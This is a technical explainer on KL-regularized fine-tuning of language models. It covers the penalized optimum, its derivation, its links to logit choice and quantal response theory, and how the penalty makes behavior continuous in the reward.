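# KL-regularized fine-tuning: how much behavioral stability it buys and what it costs in fidelity to the reward

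## What the KL penalty is, and what "stability" and "fidelity" can mean

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers have used this method mainly in the late stages of training, when they turn a model that continues text fluently into one that answers, summarizes or solves problems well. The usual argument for the penalty is that it keeps the model's behavior stable while giving up only a modest amount of reward. Whether that is right depends on what "stable" means and what the model is supposed to be faithful to.

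### Policy, reward and reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y. In reinforcement learning this is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The action can be a single token or the entire response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two views are equivalent here, because the KL divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

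Reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward for each response. One source is human judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) had labelers pick the best of four responses and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the pick. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used pairs of summaries instead, and fitted the scores so that the difference between two of them matches the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. The reward can also be computed with a check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. This is usually called a *verifiable reward*, and *SAGE* (2026) is one of many papers that write the same penalized objective for a reward of 0 or 1.

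The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the old model, used to compute the probability the old model would have given each response the trained model produces. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also be used.

### KL divergence in both directions

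For two distributions P and Q over responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

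Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each of them 50 percent, and training moves the policy to 99 percent A and 1 percent B. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is about 1.61 nats. If the reference instead gives A 99 percent and B 1 percent, and training moves the policy to an even split, the reverse KL is about 1.61 nats and the forward KL about 0.64.

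So reverse KL is two and a half times as large when the policy takes up a response that the reference almost never gives as when it nearly abandons one that the reference gives half the time. At the extremes the gap is unbounded. A policy that starts from an even split and drops B altogether has a reverse KL of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and an infinite forward KL.

The standard penalty is reverse KL, which is convenient because trainers can estimate it from responses the policy is already producing. They add up the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and subtract. Forward KL is a useful measure of what the policy has stopped doing. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in this kind of training, tracks both. In its experiments, a stronger penalty reduced reverse KL drastically while forward KL fell much more slowly, as the two-response arithmetic would suggest.

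The penalty can also use forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on math problems with a small open model and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", but these labels describe fitting a distribution to a fixed target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn against applying them when the objective includes a reward. The target then depends on the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty, and a forward-KL penalty may produce little coverage.

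### The objective

Training tries to maximize expected reward minus the weighted divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

with the divergence averaged over the training prompts. The penalty strength β is a price, in units of reward per nat. Give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and start again from the even split. Moving to 99 percent A raises the expected reward by 0.49 and costs 0.64β. At β = 0.1 the cost is 0.06 and the move is clearly worth making. At β = 1 it loses more than it gains, and a smaller shift toward A does better.

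At β = 0 only the reward matters, so any policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses is optimal, however it divides that probability among ties. As β grows, the penalty outweighs the reward and the optimal policy approaches the reference. For values of β in between, the exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

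A value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, since multiplying both by ten doesn't change the solution. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values don't carry over to a reward that is either 0 or 1, because its scale is different.

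Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also guards against over-optimization, in which the training score rises while true quality falls, by keeping responses close to those on which the reward model was reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the reference model defined part of the task in that experiment.

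The idea comes from a branch of control theory called KL control. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to fine-tuning sequence models, with a fixed copy of the pretrained network as the reference. Its experiments were on melodies and molecules, though later accounts sometimes call it a dialogue paper. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to dialogue, and Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues at OpenAI applied it to text continuation and summarization in 2019 and 2020. The penalty is still standard in training on human preferences, but *Lecture 10* (Lambert, 2026), a companion to the textbook, describes many recipes for reasoning models and agents that leave it out.

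### Three things called temperature

The literature uses "temperature" for three different settings, one of which is β. Brown and colleagues call β a temperature because a low value concentrates the policy on the highest-reward outputs and a high value spreads it out, though toward the reference policy rather than uniform randomness.

Another is the weight on an entropy bonus. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is, and reinforcement learning researchers have long added it to the reward to stop a policy from settling too early on one action. An identity that appears as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) connects it to the KL penalty:

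$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference. If the reference is uniform, the second bonus is the same for every policy, which leaves only the entropy bonus. Much of the mathematics therefore carries over, but the practical effects differ, at least for text. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a pure entropy bonus pulls every next-token distribution toward making them all equally likely, which would produce gibberish. A pretrained reference pulls toward fluent English. It is unclear how much an explicit entropy bonus helps language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without one.

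The sampling temperature T applies only when the model generates text. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes, without changing the trained weights. Lowering T sharpens the whole next-token distribution, including preferences that came from the reference. Suppose two one-token responses have equal reward and the reference gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. The optimum keeps those probabilities for every positive β, but sampling from it at T = 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 percent. Imitating a smaller β during sampling requires isolating the reward's effect. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) does this using both models. Its method amplifies the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference's, then multiplies the reference's probabilities by the result.

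Sampling temperature also works token by token, whereas β weighs whole responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show the difference with two-token responses, where *ab* has weight 0.40, *ba* and *bb* have 0.25 each, and *aa* has zero. (The weights sum to 0.9, a slip that does not affect the comparison.) Squaring the weights of whole responses gives 0.160 to those that begin with *a* and 0.125 to those that begin with *b*, so *a* leads. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead squares the total weight of each first token, 0.40 for *a* and 0.50 for *b*, which gives 0.160 and 0.250, so *b* leads. In a similar example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that open with an uncertain token get 0.213 of the probability when whole answers are sharpened and 0.308 under sampling at T = 0.5.

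Experiments often combine these settings. Ziegler and colleagues built a sampling temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 into the original model before training, so their penalty pulled the policy toward an already sharpened reference. Stiennon and colleagues ran their final human evaluations at T = 0, always taking the most likely next token, so the evaluators didn't see any variety the penalty had preserved.

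### Five senses of stability

Stability can mean *low reward sensitivity*, where a small change in the reward function produces only a small change in the policy. Such a change might occur when a team retrains its reward model on slightly different data and the scores shift a little. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this kind of stability as continuity of the map from reward functions to optimal policies. If the map is continuous, a tiny change in reward can't cause a jump in the optimal policy's behavior. This property concerns the optimal policies themselves and doesn't depend on any training run.

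Stability can mean *agreement between training runs* that use the same data, reward and β and differ only in random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that such runs sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. With a positive β and a fixed reward, the objective has one optimum, so runs can differ only if at least one has not reached it. Their runs did stop short of the optimum. On a task where they could estimate the best attainable reward, a significant gap remained after two million samples.

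Stability can mean the *absence of collapse in long training*. Some runs improve for a while and then collapse. Lambert reports that in one project on agents that work in a computer terminal, instability grew when tasks took more than ten model turns and was absent when they took fewer than five.

"Collapse" can also mean loss of variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents this mode collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalized objective often causes it. The two claims are compatible because the proof establishes that every response keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be too small for any user to notice. At β = 0.001, for example, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

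Stability can mean retaining earlier abilities. A model trained on math may get worse at translation, which researchers call forgetting. The penalty affects forgetting only indirectly, because trainers compute it on the new task's prompts, and the objective doesn't measure drift on any others.

Stability can also mean resistance to later fine-tuning, since developers and users go on training models after release. The penalty applies only to the run whose objective includes it, and the next run may use a different reference model or none. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that stayed close to its reference is easier or harder to change afterwards, because this can't be derived from the formula.

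### Three senses of fidelity

*Fidelity to the reward as given* is the simplest kind to measure. It is the share of the attainable reward that the policy achieves. For any positive β, the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective falls short of the maximum expected reward unless the reference policy already achieves it. This shortfall is the regularization bias.

*Fidelity to the true reward* concerns the quality that the score is meant to measure. The summarizers trained by Ziegler and colleagues show how a model can score well without learning that quality. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copying is quick to check and usually accurate, and the researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the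 quality the model was meant to learn. A verifiable reward reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still scores 1.

*Fidelity to the spread of human preferences* matters because people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to their comparisons scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the policy that maximizes this reward answers A every time. That policy is perfectly faithful to the score, but it never gives the answer that 30 percent of people prefer. A policy that gives up some reward can therefore be more faithful to the spread of preferences.

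Five senses of stability and three of fidelity make fifteen pairings, and each needs its own evidence. Xu proves that an entropy bonus restores continuity but sacrifices some optimality. This result concerns sensitivity to the reward and fidelity to the reward as given. It doesn't show whether runs with different seeds will produce similar policies, or whether the reward was worth pursuing. With a very large β, the policy barely responds to the reward and forgets nothing, but it also gains almost no reward. If the reward was badly wrong, that policy may still serve people better than one trained with β near zero.

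## The logit choice rule behind the penalized optimum

The exact solution given earlier, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, has a short proof. Economists and psychologists reached closely related formulas while trying to explain why people choose inconsistently. Much of what they learned about noisy choice applies to fine-tuning, but some doesn't, because a large part of their theory is about games and a policy trained on a fixed reward isn't playing one.

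### Deriving the optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a full derivation. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

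This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't generally sum to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. That term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The unique best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z.

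The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may be unable to match π* on all of them at once. Also, if the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, π* does too, however high the reward.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used, there are already 2.5 billion responses of just two tokens. But Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking the logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds) gives

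$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}+\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

The log-odds between two responses are the reference's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every response's reward changes nothing. Because rewards are divided by β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

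Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The optimal policy and the reference therefore determine the reward up to a constant. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they assume that the log-odds of a labeler preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. Substituting the expression for the reward cancels Z, so the predicted preferences depend only on the policy, the reference and β. Training is then a classification problem, in which the policy's weights are adjusted to make these predictions match the labelers' choices. The method, known as DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarization.

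### Three answers at three penalty strengths

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.29 and C 0.01. The rewards are in the opposite order, with 1.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.0 for C. At β = 1 the unscaled weights are 0.70·e¹ ≈ 1.90 for A, 0.29·e¹·⁵ ≈ 1.30 for B and 0.01·e² ≈ 0.07 for C. They sum to 3.28, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the third row of the table.

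| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

If the rewards were 2, 3 and 4 instead, the optimum at β = 1 would be the one now shown for β = 0.5.

At β = 1 the most likely answer is still the worst one. The reference makes A 70 times as likely as C, so the log-odds of C against A start at −4.25. C's reward is one point higher than A's, which adds 1/β to the log-odds. At β = 1 the total is −3.25, or odds of about 1 to 26. At β = 0.1 it is 5.75, or about 315 to 1.

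Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of C only from 2 to 5 percent, while lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it to 83 percent. C becomes more likely than A when β falls below about 0.24, and more likely than B below about 0.15. Someone who tried only values above 0.5 might conclude that training could hardly produce C.

The optimum at β = 1 stays so close to the reference because the penalty for moving far away would outweigh the extra reward. A policy that always answered C would earn the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference would be ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Its score under the objective would therefore be −2.6, compared with 1.19 for the optimum. At β = 0.1 the same policy would score 1.54, only slightly below the optimum's 1.56.

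As β shrinks, B's probability climbs from 0.29 to a peak of about 0.63 near β = 0.24 and then falls toward zero. An answer gains probability as long as its reward is above the policy's average reward, and loses probability once the average exceeds that reward. So a behavior that becomes more common under a slightly weaker penalty may disappear under a much weaker one.

### Where else the rule comes from

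In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for experiments in which people judge which of several lights or sounds is most intense. The probability of choosing each option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities. Economists can replace intensities with payoffs, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks. The rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the prediction. For example, the predicted chance of picking the better option is 67 percent when the payoffs are 1 and 2, but only 52 percent when they are 11 and 12.

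The logit rule solves both problems by replacing each payoff u with exp(λu). The precision λ sets how sharply choice follows payoff. Choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches always taking the best option as λ grows. When the reference policy is uniform, π* is exactly this rule with λ = 1/β.

Luce also derived the logit rule from the axiom that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. π* has this property, so if C were removed from the example, A and B would keep their ratio of 58 to 40 at β = 1. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that the axiom gives odd results when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or the bus. If the company paints half the buses red and the rule counts them as a new option, each of the three options gets a third. The buses' total share then rises from a half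 to two thirds, although the paint gives the commuter no reason to take the bus more often.

Almost any answer from a language model has many paraphrases, which are near-duplicates of each other. π* avoids Debreu's problem because paraphrases share the probability that the reference gives the answer. If B has two equally good wordings and the reference gives each 0.145, their combined weight is the same as that of a single B at 0.29. Under an entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform reference, an answer would gain probability simply by having more wordings.

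Most economists derive the logit rule from noise instead. A person values each option at its payoff plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit, and λ is larger when the disturbances are smaller. Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for disturbances to follow this distribution.

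The penalized optimum fits the same description if the payoff is r(y) + β log π_ref(y) and the noise is scaled by β. At β = 0.1, the adjusted payoffs are 0.96 for A, 1.38 for B and 1.54 for C. C leads B by only 0.16, so noise on a scale of 0.1 makes B the highest about 16 percent of the time.

Matějka and McKay derive the rule from the cost of paying attention, and their version contains prior weights like those of the reference. In their model a person doesn't know what each option is worth and can find out more, at a price. The price is proportional to how much the information reduces the person's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. In the best strategy, the probability of choosing option i when the payoffs are v is

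$$P_i(v)=\frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

Here λ is the cost per unit of information, so it corresponds to β and not to precision. Pᵢ⁰ is the probability of choosing option i before learning anything, averaged over all the situations that might arise. The choice rule resembles π* because the two problems have the same penalty, except that in the attention model the person also picks the reference. The total cost of information in this model is λ times the average KL divergence of the person's choice probabilities in each situation from the probabilities Pᵢ⁰.

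A simplified version of their bus-and-train example shows the difference this makes. The train is worth 0.5 for certain. The bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. At an information cost of 0.5 per nat, the best strategy takes the bus 73 percent of the time when it is fast and 27 percent when it is slow, so the prior weights are one half each. If the train is worth 0.8 instead, the best strategy at the same cost is to always take the train without checking whether the bus is fast, so the prior weight on the bus is zero.

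The reference model's weights don't adapt like this. A chooser in Matějka and McKay's model who was certain in advance that C had the highest reward would put all the prior weight on C. The reference gives C 1 percent because of its earlier training, which didn't use this reward. So their argument justifies the shape of the formula but gives no reason to think that a particular reference's weights are good.

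Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They therefore view training as variational inference, a search among the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. The last line of the derivation above supports this view, because maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*).

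If the reward comes from human comparisons, 1/β is the number of times the optimum counts the evidence from those comparisons. In the earlier example, where people split 70 to 30 between two answers, the fitted reward difference was 0.85. At β = 1, this evidence multiplies the prior odds by 7/3, the odds in the human choices. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, as though the same evidence had arrived ten times. Bayes' rule would count it only once, so a small β may still be the right choice, but it needs a different justification.

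Korbak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that the concentration on top-scoring responses at β = 0 would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. They also cite a method that minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. The mathematics can't settle whether they are right, because both descriptions have the same optimum. The answer depends on what the model is for. A spread of answers is part of the goal for a model that should reflect a range of plausible text, but it is of little use to a person who wants one correct diagnosis. If variety matters, developers could in principle put it into the reward.

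The Bayesian reading helps separate two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain the observation that reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Noisy players facing each other

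In all these accounts, a single chooser faces fixed payoffs. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on what the other players do, and they choose noisily too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds noisily to expected payoffs that account for the other players' noise. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that when all players respond to the current choice probabilities, their responses produce the same probabilities.

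Goeree and colleagues illustrate it with a lopsided game of matching pennies. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row earns 10 for Top–Left, 2 for Bottom–Right and 1 otherwise. Column earns 1 for Top–Left or Bottom–Right and 2 otherwise.

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Right. Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by 9 − 10q, and Right's exceeds Left's by 2p − 1. With logit choice, the equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

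$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(9-10q)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2p-1)}}.$$

Solving them numerically gives the following probabilities.

| Precision λ | Top | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At zero precision, both players choose at random. As precision grows without limit, play approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In that equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, despite the prize of 10, because otherwise Column would do better by choosing one side every time. At intermediate precision, Row plays Top more than half the time because of the prize, and Column only partly adjusts.

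People in laboratory experiments behave more like the middle of the table. They choose Top well over half the time and Right less than 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues estimated a single precision from this game and a second game in which the prize was 10/9. The resulting equilibrium missed the exact frequencies but correctly predicted the direction of both departures from Nash.

Because λ always multiplies a payoff in the logit version, multiplying every payoff by five should have the same effect as multiplying λ by five. In the table, that would move play from the row for λ = 1 to the row for λ = 5. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this kind of prediction in 2000 by varying the size of the payoffs in asymmetric games with two players and two options each, in which the only Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomize. They found little support for the predicted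 effect. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, add that the logit model failed to fit these data when both players had the same precision, which led McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber to propose a version in which players differ.

A 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey suggests the same thing. In their centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. The last decision is an ordinary choice, since nobody moves afterwards. In the four-move version, the last player could take $3.20 or pass and get $1.60, and 75 percent took. In the six-move version, the amounts were $12.80 and $6.40, and 85 percent took. A logit rule that fits the first figure predicts about 99 percent for the second, because the difference in payoffs is four times as large. A version of Luce's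 ratio rule, which Goeree and colleagues prefer for this game, predicts the same rate in both versions, and their fitted value is 69 percent. Actual behavior seems to fall somewhere between the two rules, though some of those who passed may have been generous rather than careless, since passing in the shorter game cost the last player $1.60 and gave the other player $5.60 more.

These results are evidence against describing people with a fixed precision, but they don't affect the scaling rule for π*, which follows algebraically from the objective. With an exact optimizer, doubling the reward would produce the same policy as halving β.

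### Whether noise can explain anything

Quantal response equilibrium had fitted many experiments well, but Haile and colleagues raised a more basic question about how impressive that was. They proved that if the noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, the theory can match any behavior in a game with finitely many options, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

Goeree and colleagues give an example with two options that pay 1 and 2, where a person picks the option with the higher payoff after noise is added. The noise on the better option is always zero. The noise on the worse one is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise, so it averages zero. The +2 makes the worse option look better, so a person who fully obeys the theory takes it 90 percent of the time. Different noise can just as easily produce any other percentage.

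In this construction the two noise terms are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues showed that giving them the same distribution doesn't help if they can depend on each other. Their second construction places both terms on a circle and keeps the first a fixed distance ahead of the second. Each term on its own is then uniformly distributed, but the first is usually slightly larger than the second. In the rare cases when the first has wrapped around the circle, it is much smaller.

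Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) noise, which rules out both tricks. The noise then can't systematically favor any option. Two options with equal payoffs must be equally likely to be chosen, and an option with a higher payoff can't be less likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff. In the matching-pennies game, this confines Top to frequencies above 0.5 and Right to frequencies from 0.5 to 0.9, which is a fifth of the possible combinations. If the noise is also logit, with the same precision for both players, the possible equilibria lie on a single curve.

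The reply is correct, and Haile and colleagues had already granted that i.i.d. noise makes testable predictions. How much the assumption rules out depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, it allows any rate of cooperation below one half, and Goeree and colleagues admit that this is a weak restriction. The assumption may also be false. Haile and colleagues suggest that larger payoffs might come with larger errors, and that similar options might have similar errors. They also observe that many studies estimate a new precision for each set of payoffs, which gives up the most informative test. They would rather hold the noise fixed and check whether the theory predicts how behavior changes between games.

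Fine-tuning doesn't face this objection, because nobody has to infer the noise from behavior. The developer chooses β and the reference, a computer evaluates the reward function, and together these determine π*. If a trained model differs from π*, training hasn't reached the optimum, and changing the assumed noise can't account for the difference.

Under i.i.d. noise, a person is more likely to choose an option with higher utility. This restriction doesn't carry over to π* either. At β = 1, the policy in the three-answer example gives its highest probability to A, the answer with the lowest reward. The ratio of each answer's probability to its reference probability does follow the order of the rewards, at 0.83 for A, 1.37 for B and 2.26 for C. A sample of a fine-tuned model's answers is therefore poor evidence of which answers had high rewards unless the reference's answers are available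 for comparison.

### When the equilibrium matters

In standard fine-tuning, the reward for a response does not depend on how often the policy produces it, whether the reward comes from a frozen reward model or from a check on whether the final answer is correct. There is also no opponent whose behavior affects the reward, so the choice rule is enough without the equilibrium.

When a model trains against itself, a response's payoff depends on the opposing policy. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. A response's payoff is its chance of beating a response from the opposing policy. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

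One reason for doing this is that a group's preferences can be circular. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three equally common types of people compare responses D, E and F. One type always prefers E to D, another D to F, and the third F to E, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the group, E beats D, D beats F, and F beats E, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can represent this, since each response would need a higher score than the one it beats. If the type that prefers E to D is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model scores D highest, and a policy that maximizes this score always answers D, even though most comparisons between D and E favor E. The Nash equilibrium mixes all three responses almost equally.

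Adding a KL penalty to this game gives a quantal response equilibrium with reference weights. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where 𝒫(y ≻ π*) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π*. It is the same formula as before, except that π* now appears on both sides. For any positive β there is exactly one solution. Both players use the same policy at that solution, so trainers can keep a single model in memory and let it play against itself.

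The choice rule alone gives a different answer from the equilibrium. Suppose the reference gives D a probability of 0.8 and E and F 0.1 each, the three types are equally common, and β is 0.1. If the opponent always plays the reference, the payoffs are fixed and the optimum is about 0.69 for D, 0.28 for E and 0.03 for F. But this optimum makes E much more common than it was in the reference, and F beats E, so F should have a probability above 0.03. At the equilibrium, the probabilities are about 0.63 for D, 0.30 for E and 0.07 for F.

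Reaching that point is also harder than maximizing a fixed reward, because every update to the policy changes the payoffs for the next one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple self-play converges, but the guarantee may require a strong penalty. The paper also proposes solving a series of intermediate games, each with stronger regularization than the original. This removes the minimum on β, so a developer who wants a weak penalty on the final policy can still be sure that training will converge.

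## Why the penalty makes behavior continuous in the reward

Without a penalty, the optimal policy can change completely when the reward barely changes. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 1 and all others score lower. Any division of probability between the two is then optimal. If a retrained reward model raises either one to 1.000001, the only optimal policy gives that response every time, so a difference of one millionth determines which response the policy always gives.

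### The cliff at a tie

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu treats text generation as a series of decisions, one per token. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The optimal value of a token is the total discounted reward that follows if the model picks that token and then continues as well as possible.

Optimal values vary smoothly with the reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ/(1−γ), because a change of δ at every step adds up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + ⋯. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100δ.

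A tiny change in reward can't add a token that was far from optimal to the set of best tokens, but it can remove one that was tied for best. Xu proves that if m tokens tie and the policy chooses among them uniformly, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move the policy by a total variation distance of (m−1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten. A rule that always picks one of the tied tokens is no more stable, since a small bonus for another one makes it switch. Arbitrarily small changes can cause these jumps only when there is a tie. If the best response's reward is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, it remains the best when every reward changes by less than 0.1.

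A jump between tied responses barely changes the reward, but it matters when the responses differ in something the reward leaves out. Xu argues that this is a bigger concern for language models than for a Go program, because only winning matters in Go, while the user of a language model reads the text. Ties are especially common when the reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer, since every response with a correct final answer scores 1, however long or muddled it is.

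### A bound on how far the policy moves

Xu proves that an entropy bonus of weight α removes the cliff. For any two reward functions R₁ and R₂, the optimal policies at each step satisfy

$$d_{TV}(\pi_1,\pi_2)\le\frac{\|R_1-R_2\|_\infty}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)},$$

where the numerator is the largest difference between the two reward functions anywhere.

Xu doesn't prove such a bound for the KL penalty, but describes it as a tie-breaker that picks the optimal policy closest to the reference. That description fits the limit as β approaches zero, where the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses and divides it among them in the reference's proportions. The limiting policy is still discontinuous in the reward, so continuity requires a β above zero. For example, if the reference is split 50/50 between two responses tied for the highest reward, so is the limiting policy, and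 any difference in their rewards, however small, moves it to 100/0.

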